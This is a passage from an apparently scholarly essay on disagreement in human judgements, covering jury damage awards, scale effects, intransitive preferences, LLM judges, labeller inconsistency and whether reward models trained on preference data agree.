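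Discussion also raised the awards. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, gives the example of a jury whose members privately chose sums between $200,000 and $10 million and then agreed on $50 million. On the punishment scale, discussion made severe juries more severe and lenient juries more lenient. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, attribute the rise in dollar awards to jurors finding arguments for a higher award more convincing than arguments for a lower one.

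Discussion raised the juries' dollar awards, and on an open-ended scale the spread of answers tends to grow with their average. Schkade and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the extra variation.

### Exxon's money and other objections

Exxon helped pay for this research and had a strong interest in the results, since it was fighting a large punitive award. When the US Supreme Court overturned that $2.5 billion award in 2008, Justice David Souter wrote about how unpredictable punitive damages were but declined to rely on these studies because of who had funded them, according to the ABA Journal's *Souter's 'Great Mystery Footnote' Disses Exxon-Funded Research*. The researchers said that Exxon bore no responsibility for their conclusions. The funding is a good reason to be careful with their proposals for taking decisions away from juries, but a weaker reason to doubt the contrast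 between the scales, which fits a long record of experiments on lights and sounds.

The law professor Neal Feigenson raises objections to the statistics. The researchers found that different sections of the public ranked the cases almost identically by punishment, with a typical correlation of 0.99 between men and women, rich and poor, and so on. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, points out that individuals' rankings had correlations of only 0.50 to 0.60, and that averaging large groups will make almost any moderate agreement look nearly perfect. A standard formula shows by how much. If two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two random groups of *n* people should have a correlation of

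$$R = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With *r* at 0.55 and groups of 100, this gives 0.99. So men and women have nearly the same moral views on average in these cases, but any two jurors may still disagree a good deal. People in the experiment shared values only in this looser sense.

Feigenson also argues, only partly correctly, that a bounded scale makes agreement look better than it is. People who picked numbers from 0 to 6 at random would have a correlation of about zero, so the limits of the scale can't create agreement by themselves. But they do keep a few extreme answers from outweighing the rest, whereas a few enormous awards in dollars can lower the correlation. Sunstein and colleagues accept that awards look fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, where the step from $1 million to $10 million counts the same as the step from $10,000 to $100,000, but they reply that defendants have to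 pay in dollars.

Feigenson also argues that 0.42 isn't obviously weak, since scores on the American law-school admission test predict first-year grades about equally well. But the test predicts how people will do in a different task a year later, while the juries were judging the same cases on the same facts, so it seems fair to expect closer agreement from them. Feigenson accepts that the awards vary considerably. He is more doubtful about how far the finding extends, since most real punitive awards come from business disputes and deliberate wrongs, which the experiments left out.

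### Overall preferences among AI replies

Labellers who compare chatbot replies only say which reply is better, so they don't have to invent a scale. If they agree less about which reply is better overall than about which is more helpful or which is safer, an open-ended scale can't be the cause.

In Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF study, labellers agreed less when they gave one overall preference than when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on overall preference for replies from the same round of training. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from coin tossing and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures are about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23, so the drop is proportionally larger than in the raw percentages.

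Labellers might disagree in the way Kuhn described, sharing the same values but weighting them differently. For example, one reply to a question about becoming a serial killer might follow the user's instructions well, while another might refuse and mention the law. Two labellers could agree that the first is more helpful and the second is safer, but still prefer different replies overall.

If every labeller had always chosen the safer reply, their overall preferences would have matched as often as their safety judgements did, 66.53% of the time. They actually matched about 5 percentage points less often, which suggests that the labellers were not all following that rule. The gap gives a rough idea of how much disagreement the weights added.

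However, several other factors could also explain the result of this comparison. Early on, labellers had trouble separating helpfulness from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote one guide to the categories of harm and another on how to rank the two criteria separately. Of roughly 200 candidates, they kept only the 70 or so whose answers matched the researchers' own at least 90% of the time. They also checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample.

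All this would tend to raise agreement on the separate criteria. Dai and colleagues say they kept the rest of the procedure the same when they asked for an overall preference, but a guide to separating two criteria doesn't cover how to trade one against the other. Labellers' agreement with the researchers also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%, when they gave an overall preference. This could mean labellers and researchers weighed the criteria differently, or only that the researchers had never explained what they wanted.

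A better comparison would give labellers a guide to the overall question as detailed as the one for the separate criteria, including a rule for when the criteria conflict. If labellers then agreed as much on the overall question as on the separate criteria, missing instructions would explain the gap. The current result is decent evidence that an overall preference is harder to agree on, but weaker evidence about why it is harder.

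Labellers also disagreed often when asked about each value separately. They differed on nearly a third of the pairs even when judging only helpfulness.

### The same order at different levels

People can agree on how to rank things but disagree about how high to score them overall. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, found this in tests of how chatbots treat disabled people. Four evaluators, who between them had experience of several kinds of disability, rated 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The prompts covered 12 categories of harm, such as stereotyping, pity and dangerous advice. The evaluators ranked the categories in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

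So people may use a scale differently even when it has a top and a bottom. The simulated Texas juries showed less of this variation because taking the median of 12 people reduces the effect of a harsh or lenient rater. The 0.99 is also partly a result of averaging, since each category contained at least ten prompts. On individual prompts, agreement about harmfulness was lower, at 0.63 on a measure that corrects for chance.

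When a cutoff determines which prompts count as harmful, two evaluators who rank the prompts in the same order can still disagree because one gives higher ratings. Suppose one evaluator rates three prompts 1, 2 and 3, and the other rates them 3, 4 and 5. If a rating of 3 or more counts as harmful, the first will report one harmful prompt and the second will report three.

Kim and colleagues also asked evaluators to label 525 chatbot replies as either harmful or safe, with two evaluators per reply. The two disagreed on 27.2% of the replies, and agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.31. Agreement was lowest for pity, at 0.09, and higher for physical harm and stereotyping. Different thresholds for calling a reply harmful could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because the evaluators may also have disagreed about what counts as pity.

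Comparing replies in pairs avoids the problem of different levels, because a labeller who is equally harsh on every reply still prefers the same ones. But comparisons don't show whether either reply is acceptable. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset that are meant to teach a model to be harmless. In about 44% of the conversations they labelled, the reply chosen as less harmful was still harmful. A developer who wants to set a limit on harm, as Dai and colleagues did, therefore needs some absolute judgements, and people's levels differ on those.

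### Fixed formulas and case-by-case judgement

If people share a ranking but not a scale, one solution is to let them give the rating and have a formula turn it into the final number. Sunstein and colleagues tried this with their jury data. For medium-sized and large companies separately, they fitted a curve of the form

$$D = aP^{b}$$

where *P* is the punishment rating, *D* is the award in dollars, and *a* and *b* are constants chosen to match the public's median awards. They then compared two ways of estimating what the public as a whole would award. One used the verdict of a 12-person dollar jury. The other took the verdict of a 12-person punishment jury and put it through the formula.

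Punishment juries with the formula came closer to the public's median award than dollar juries did in 25 of the 28 versions, and in the typical version the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. In one case, the dollar juries missed the median by an average of $913,481, and the punishment juries with the formula missed it by $402,414. The researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same data, which probably makes it look slightly more accurate than it is, though a curve with only two constants has limited ability to fit chance patterns. The comparison also treats the public's median award as the right answer, so it doesn't test whether that award is fair.

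Psychologists had already found that simple formulas could beat expert judgement at prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that compared people's predictions with weighted sums calculated from the same information about the same cases. In one study, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula that gave every piece of information equal weight reached 0.60, and formulas with random weights of the right sign averaged 0.51.

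A formula is more consistent than a person because the same inputs always give the same output. More surprisingly, Dawes found that this consistency didn't reduce accuracy, even when nobody had chosen the weights carefully. Crude weights work well when the criteria tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and past grades usually do. Suppose two criteria have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the weight on one gives totals that correlate 0.98 with the equally weighted totals, so hardly any choices change. If the criteria instead have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the two sets of totals drops to 0.71, and many choices change.

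The three medicine replies are closer to the second situation, because no reply does well on everything. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict when users ask for something dangerous. Dawes's results therefore don't show that any reasonable weights will do for a chatbot. In his studies, the answers could also be checked against outcomes such as grades, but there is no such check on how a reply balances kindness and caution.

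Trained professionals can disagree widely, which strengthens the case for formulas. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein, describes a *noise audit* of an insurance company, in which an organisation gives several of its professionals the same cases and measures how far their judgements differ. The company's executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, as when one asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

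These underwriters disagreed even though they had the same employer, the same facts and long experience of setting prices, so experience with a dollar scale doesn't necessarily produce agreement. They may have estimated the risks differently or balanced profit against winning the customer differently, and we can't tell which from an audit of final prices. A pricing formula would remove the disagreement in either case, but its weights could still be wrong.

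### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would control the values people hold, the weights they put on them, the facts of each case, and the scale for their answers. If all four stayed fixed, any disagreement would come from a mistake in arithmetic, so the experimenters would have to let them vary one at a time.

Researchers could recruit people who care about the same criteria and give them all the same scores for the same replies, such as the nine scores for the medicine replies. They could then randomly assign participants to groups that differ in only one respect.

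| What differs between groups | What stays the same | Cause it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 0 to 6, in dollars, or in dollars with a reference award | Criteria, stated weights, facts | The scale |
| Participants' own weights or stated weights | Criteria, facts, scale | Different weights |
| Scores already given or participants' own scores | Criteria, stated weights, scale | Different readings of the facts |

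The experimenters should also ask each person to judge some cases twice, since people who don't always agree with themselves can't be expected to agree perfectly with others. They should measure in advance how much weight people give each value, by asking how much caution they would give up for a certain gain in helpfulness. If people who gave the same answers to those questions also made the same choices, the disagreement between the others would mostly reflect different priorities. If they still disagreed, the experimenters could check whether this happened mainly on pairs that participants said they couldn't rank, and whether a small improvement to one reply failed to settle the choice. That pattern would be evidence that their shared values had left the choice open.

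## How often preference data contain conflicts that one score cannot represent

The medicine example assumed that labellers split into equal groups with three conflicting rankings. Liu and colleagues assumed random rankings when they proved that cycles become almost certain as replies are added. If real preferences seldom conflict in these ways, a single score may lose very little. Psychologists have looked for cycles in individual people's preferences since the 1950s, and researchers have recently started looking for cycles in data about chatbots.

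### Choosing partners and gambles

The mathematician Kenneth May published an early test in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
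| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

As with the medicine replies, X beats Y on two criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Seventeen students (27%) chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Majorities of the group made the same three choices, by 39 to 23, 57 to 5 and 33 to 29 respectively.

May's 17 cycles are weaker evidence than they seem, because each student judged each pair only once and we can't tell how many would have given the same answers again. Someone with a firm ranking who makes a mistake on one answer in ten will show a cycle 9% of the time. If every student had answered each pair independently, with the same odds as the group, about 19 of the 62 would have produced this cycle by chance.

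In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Each step along the list raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Tversky expected people choosing between neighboring gambles to ignore the small difference in chance and take the larger prize, but to prefer the last gamble to the first because the difference in chance was too big to ignore. The fireplace example has the same structure. He picked eight of 18 people because a pre-test suggested they might choose this way, and had them judge each of the ten pairs 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it more than half the time, and by that standard most of the eight had cycles.

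### When changing preferences look like a cycle

A person's choices can count as cyclic by Tversky's standard even if her ranking on any given day is not. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so her ranking is ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

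A person who switches between transitive rankings still has to obey a limit. If $P_{xy}$ is how often she chooses *x* over *y*, then for any three options

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1$$

Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Each preference is absent on at most 10% of occasions, so both are present on at least 80%. If his preferences are transitive, he also prefers A to C on those occasions, so he should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If he does so only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain his choices, even though his majority choices form a consistent ranking.

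Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Violations were no more common than the 5% that chance would produce. Later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment also failed to find his pattern, according to *Risky decision making*. Similarly, in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, every participant's moral choices fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, while a model with one fixed ranking and few errors fitted poorly.

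Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person who held the cycle A over B over C over A two-thirds of the time, and the reverse cycle the rest of the time, would produce exactly the first adviser's percentages. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. He would look instead at the whole pattern of answers a person gives within one block of questions, where a real cycle would show up. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a model that allows cycles to six replications of Tversky's task. The model described most individuals very well, and many of them failed Tversky's majority test in the way it predicted. But the first adviser fails that test too, so failing it doesn't prove that a person's preferences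 are cyclic.

On balance, the evidence for stable cycles in individuals is weak. This weakens the case that people are irrational, but it is less helpful for building a reward model. The first adviser has a sensible ranking every day, but her choices overall have the same percentages as the votes on the medicine replies, so no set of scores can reproduce them. A single labeller who thinks mainly about caution on one day and kindness on another therefore creates the same problem as three groups of labellers.

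In many experiments, people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists have often concluded from these reversals that people have no stable preferences between the gambles. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out how far choices and prices could differ if preferences were stable but answers were noisy. Under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments fell clearly outside that range. Newer data linked each person's choices to their own prices, which can reveal instability that averages over many people hide. Using these data, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, although this test also assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions.

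### Human votes on chatbots

To find a cycle among three replies, researchers need people's judgements on all three pairs, which large datasets often lack. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but nearly all came from a collection that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. That collection labels a later comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Such labels can't form a cycle within a discussion, because they come from a single score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as "often intransitive" and uses a procedure meant to find and correct cycles. Its evidence is that the corrected labels agree better with carefully checked ones, which doesn't show how many cycles there were.

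The clearest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, where the items being scored are whole chatbots. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, after dropping ties and any pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes. Xing converted each pair's vote share into the score gap that would produce it, then found the set of scores, one per chatbot, that best fit all the gaps. These scores left 4.2% of the sum of squared gaps unexplained.

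Some mismatch is inevitable in a limited number of votes. Xing estimated how much by simulating 2,000 sets of votes from scores that were exactly right. The unmatched part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in 20, so the observed 4.2% is unlikely to be noise alone (*p* = 0.008). The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side (*p* = 0.06).

The misfit is also small. The best-fitting Arena scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise. The two-to-one cycle among the medicine replies loses 0.082 bits, about 60 times the corrected figure. A cycle in which every winner got 52% of the vote would lose about as much as the corrected Arena figure. But that figure averages over all kinds of questions, and replies to a single difficult question could conflict far more.

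*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) points out that a misfit doesn't have to come from a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities rank the options A, B, C without conflict. But the first two percentages each imply a score gap of 0.41, and these gaps add up, so A should beat C 69% of the time, not 60%. In Xing's data, no single group of three chatbots stood out as a clear cycle.

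The misfit could also arise because some people look more closely than others. Xing examined an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. People who vote on chatbot answers may agree about what makes an answer good but differ in how often they notice it.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' scores implied. Correcting for such similarities barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Similarly, the kind medicine reply with one clumsy sentence fixed could easily beat the original without gaining much on the brusque reply. The votes therefore fit the small-improvement argument, but they don't show that any options are incommensurable, because near-copies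 may simply be easier to compare.

### Cycles among AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare replies, and these judges are easier to test because researchers can ask them unlimited questions. Reported rates of intransitivity vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for one set of GPT-4o labels. *Close and Sort* (2026) reports at least one cycle in the majority preferences of 1,249 of 3,600 sets of AI judgements (35%).

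In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), LLM judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Average rates of transitivity violations ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%, but for one judge and criterion, two-thirds of the documents had at least one violation. The paper interprets this contrast as a sign that inconsistency is concentrated in certain documents, but the number of comparisons per document may explain most of it. Eight summaries contain 56 groups of three, so if each group independently had a 2% chance of violating transitivity, about 68% of documents would have at least one violation.

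Random error alone could also produce rates this low. A judge with a fixed ranking who errs in 5% of comparisons would show a cycle in nearly 5% of triples. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo was less transitive when the systems it compared were close in quality. Random error would produce the same pattern, because it easily flips a near-even choice.

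A preference for whichever reply comes first can also create cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found that the more capable ones had fewer cycles. On a set of Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position. On a second set of tasks, the correlation was weaker, at −0.25, and could easily be due to chance.

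Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided sampling noise by reading the probability of each answer directly from five language models instead of collecting repeated answers. They gave the models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon and a woman throwing her cat across a room, and asked which was morally worse. Each set of 21 comparisons covered seven moral values. Each model judged a set at each of six levels of severity and in each of two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets in total.

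| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches the likelier answer on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking matches, with at least 90% probability on every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 |

Sampling error can't explain the cycles in the 24 sets that failed the first test, but the way the questions were presented might. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking or the cycles it produced.

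When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the first and the third test, and their rankings were almost the same. They call this an illusion created by averaging. That is probably right for averaging across levels of severity, but averaging across the two orders of presentation also cancels any bias towards the first description, which is a legitimate correction. Because they did both at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the result.

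Averaging can also create cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with 0.6, and A over C with 0.9 in one set of answers, and that in another set the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0. The first set fits the ranking A, B, C, and the second fits B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which put A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in models' pooled answers to this kind of averaging and tries to recover the separate rankings behind them.

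Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first, and they don't know whether reasoning would reduce the number of cycles. If more capable models do have fewer cycles, the study's figures may also overstate how common cycles are in today's judges. A cycle in an AI judge's answers is evidence about that judge, not about the people whose preferences it stands in for.

### The same labeller and the same reply

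Human labellers do not always agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings that the same person gave to similar items in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful prompts are, both on scales of about 100 points. The ratings differed by at least 15 points, the paper's threshold for inconsistency, in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (36%).

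These headline figures are too high as estimates of self-contradiction. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the PRISM pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. Different replies may reasonably get different scores. In many of the PluriHarms pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other.

The stricter tests are more informative. In PRISM, 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings were for the same prompt, reply and chatbot. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 pairs reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified the pairs by their own reading and included only pairs that were already inconsistent,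 so the counts don't show how common such ratings are overall.

PluriHarms does give one. It had three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 281 pairs of ratings for them.

| Difference between one person's two ratings | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

In about three of every ten pairs of ratings, a labeller's two scores differed by more than 15 points when only the wording had changed. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. These results come from only three pairs of prompts, so they are weak evidence for a general estimate.

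Inconsistent labellers also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Removing these labellers raised the average rating and changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases results in one direction. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be automatic, however, because a labeller who rates every prompt 100 cannot be inconsistent.

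These data come from people and show reversals rather than cycles. Because they are ratings, some of the reversals may come from changes in how harshly people rated, which wouldn't affect comparisons.

### One person with several priorities

A labeller who contradicts herself may be careless, or she may have several firm priorities that conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026) model the second case mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, each priority concerns how an automated system should behave across all cases, and it ranks every possible decision rule completely and transitively. However, the labeller may not be able to combine these rankings into one.

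In the model, forced comparisons can mislead a developer in two ways. One is that some priorities depend on how the rule handles other cases. Suppose a clinic has one free place on Monday and one on Tuesday, and each day a patient from the city and one from the countryside want it. Someone who cares about proportionality wants one place to go to each area. If a developer asks her who should get Monday's place, she can't answer until she knows who gets Tuesday's. She may pick at random, and the developer will conclude that she doesn't care.

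Scoring each day separately can't express her view. If the city patient gets Monday's place, the countryside patient must score higher on Tuesday, and vice versa. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind can be impossible to detect from comparisons within single cases, however many are collected. The difficulty comes from scoring one case at a time. A single number could express her view if it scored the whole rule, giving 1 to any rule that splits the places and 0 to the rest.

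Chatbot developers could easily run into this problem. A labeller might want a chatbot to be equally likely to tell men and women with the same symptoms to see a doctor, but she can't express that by comparing two replies to one patient.

The second failure occurs even when the labeller can judge a case by each priority separately. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a runaway trolley will kill either 1,000 people or the labeller's mother. Saving the most lives and protecting her family are both strong priorities, and she may be unable to choose between them with any authority. In another, the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and none of her priorities gives her a reason to choose either one. If she must answer anyway, she may choose at random in both cases, and the data will look the same.

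Standard score-based models, including Bradley–Terry, describe the special case in which neither problem exists. They assume that each priority applies to a case independently of the others, and that the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other gives a single difference in score. The difference is therefore 0 both when each option has five units of evidence and when neither has any. These models treat any hesitation as noise around that difference. If someone's preferences fit these assumptions, forcing them to choose loses no important information.

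Flanigan and Si tested the second failure on simulated people. Each priority these people had concerned one known feature of the options. When they settled hard choices at random, by a bias, or by a fixed order of priority, the learning program's accuracy dropped a lot on some measures and modestly on others. When they could report indecision instead, the program needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences.

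The improvement appeared even when a single "undecided" answer covered both conflict and indifference. This partly answers Wang's worry that labellers couldn't tell incommensurable replies from tied ones, since they may not need to. Participants in the apartment experiments did use such an option. But the simulations that showed faster learning used the same model of priorities as the program, so the improvement may be smaller with real labellers.

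### The missing measurement

There is fairly good evidence from human data that labellers often rate the same content differently on different occasions, and that the mismatch between chatbots' scores and the public's Arena votes is slightly but detectably larger than chance would explain. It is still an assumption that a labeller's own preferences among replies form real cycles, or that her conflicting priorities cause her inconsistency. The Arena votes also don't show how often groups of people have strong cycles over replies to a single question.

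None of these studies had the same labellers compare every pair among three replies to one question, then repeat the comparisons on another day. Doing so would separate the explanations quite sharply. If labellers slipped on one answer in ten, someone with a real cycle would show it in both sessions 53% of the time. Someone with a firm ranking would show the same cycle twice less than 1% of the time, even if the ranking changed between sessions. Allowing a third answer, "I can't decide", would help to show whether labellers who changed their minds had been sure of their original choice.

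## Do reward models trained on the same preferences agree?

Jurors who agree about how badly a company behaved can still award very different sums. Reward models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train several on the same comparisons and check whether they rank new replies in the same order.

If reward models trained on the same preferences disagree, there are two likely causes. The first is estimation error. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and its training involves random steps, so its scores are slightly wrong. This would happen even if every labeller cared only about correctness. The second is that the labellers' choices don't settle how to trade one value against another. If labellers seldom had to choose between a cautious reply and a helpful one, many ways of weighting caution against helpfulness will fit their choices about equally well, and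 each reward model may learn a different one.

Suppose two reward models both add up helpfulness and caution. Model 1 weights helpfulness at 1 and caution at 0.5, and Model 2 reverses these weights. The table shows how far one reply leads the other in each of three pairs.

| Pair | Lead on helpfulness | Lead on caution | Model 1's gap | Model 2's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
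| Slightly better | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conflicting | 3 | −2.6 | 1.7 | −1.1 |

The different weights reverse only the conflicting pair, but estimation error could reverse it too. If both models used a weight of 0.75 for each criterion, the conflicting pair would have a gap of 0.3, the same as the slightly better pair, and a small error could flip either. So frequent disagreement over conflicting pairs isn't enough to show that a trade-off is unsettled. A fair test would compare conflicting pairs with equally close pairs that involve no conflict.

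### Ten scores from one network

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, on a mixture of public preference data. They then froze the body of the network and trained ten separate final layers, or *heads*, on the same comparisons. Each head turns the network's 2,048 internal features of a reply into one score.

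On four sets of test questions, the heads gave quite different scores to the same reply. The median variance was above 3.8 in every set, which is a standard deviation of about 2 points. A gap of 2 points between two replies corresponds to an 88% preference. But the heads' scores could vary this much even if their preferences were the same. If one head added 5 to every score for a question, the variance would rise and no preference would change.

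Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the variance in the gap between the preferred reply's score and the rejected one's, which was also substantial. Differences in scale could explain this variance, though constant shifts couldn't. For example, three heads with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 have a variance of 4, and all prefer the same reply. Three heads with gaps of −1, 1 and 1 have a smaller variance, 1.3, even though one of them prefers the other reply.

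How often two heads put a pair in opposite orders is the more useful measure, and the variance alone doesn't determine it. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a variance of 4, two randomly chosen heads will disagree about 43% of the time when the average gap is 1 and about 0.3% of the time when it is 6.

The frozen network also makes the experiment hard to interpret. All ten heads used the same features, so fully separate training runs might disagree more. But with fixed features and varied enough comparisons, a head has only one best set of weights, so ten heads trained for long enough should end up nearly identical. Training stopped after half a pass through the data, so some of the spread probably comes from the heads' random starting values, especially for combinations of features about which the comparisons provide little information.

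In one of the paper's examples, the ten models gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. That question hardly sets one value against another, so the spread more likely comes from shifted scales or estimation error than from values.

Repeated training seems to produce reward models of similar overall quality. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured how much their results varied by chance and decided to ignore differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2, a public test. Most of their reward models scored between 0.5 and 0.65 on it. Giving the same AI judge different replies to compare changed the score by up to 0.115, which is far more than the variation from chance.

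Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar rankings, though. Two reward models that each judge 80% of pairs correctly could make the same mistakes, or make entirely different ones and disagree on 40% of pairs.

### Ten public reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) directly compared how ten public reward models ranked answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They recorded each model's scores for more than 7,000 possible answers, including "Sliced bread" and "Freedom of the press".

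*Kendall's τ* measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average between two reward models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way and 22% the opposite way. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Other first choices included "Compassion", "Sports bra" and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

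This is a weak test of whether the same preferences lead to the same scores. The models differed in size and developer, and they weren't all trained on the same data. Christian and colleagues note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to particular training choices. The test also used answers of only a few words, while most of the comparisons used to train a reward model involve longer replies. Two models trained on the same data might agree more than these did, especially about ordinary replies.

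The researchers also compared the models with votes from the website EloEverything, where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of the same items. The average correlation between a model's ranking and the voters' ranking was only 0.29, which means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order in both. The voters weren't a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question ("Which do you rank higher?"), which probably explains some of the difference.

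Even so, the models agreed with each other much more than with the voters, and some of the rankings they shared look like errors. The voters' top item, "Universe", ranked about 320th on average among the models. "Black people" ranked about 200th among voters and about 6,600th on average among the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected replies used for training, so the models learn to give the names themselves low scores. So agreement between reward models is not good evidence that they represent people's values correctly.

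### The language model underneath

The same developer trained two of the ten public models on the same preference data, but started one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to versions of "love", while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

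Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a general pattern. They used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as freedom and success, or with *communion*, such as love and friendship. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed.

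The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. The Llama-based models therefore also leaned towards communion, but less strongly.

The difference exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues showed this by running the formula for ideal RLHF with a penalty in reverse, to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama:

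$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

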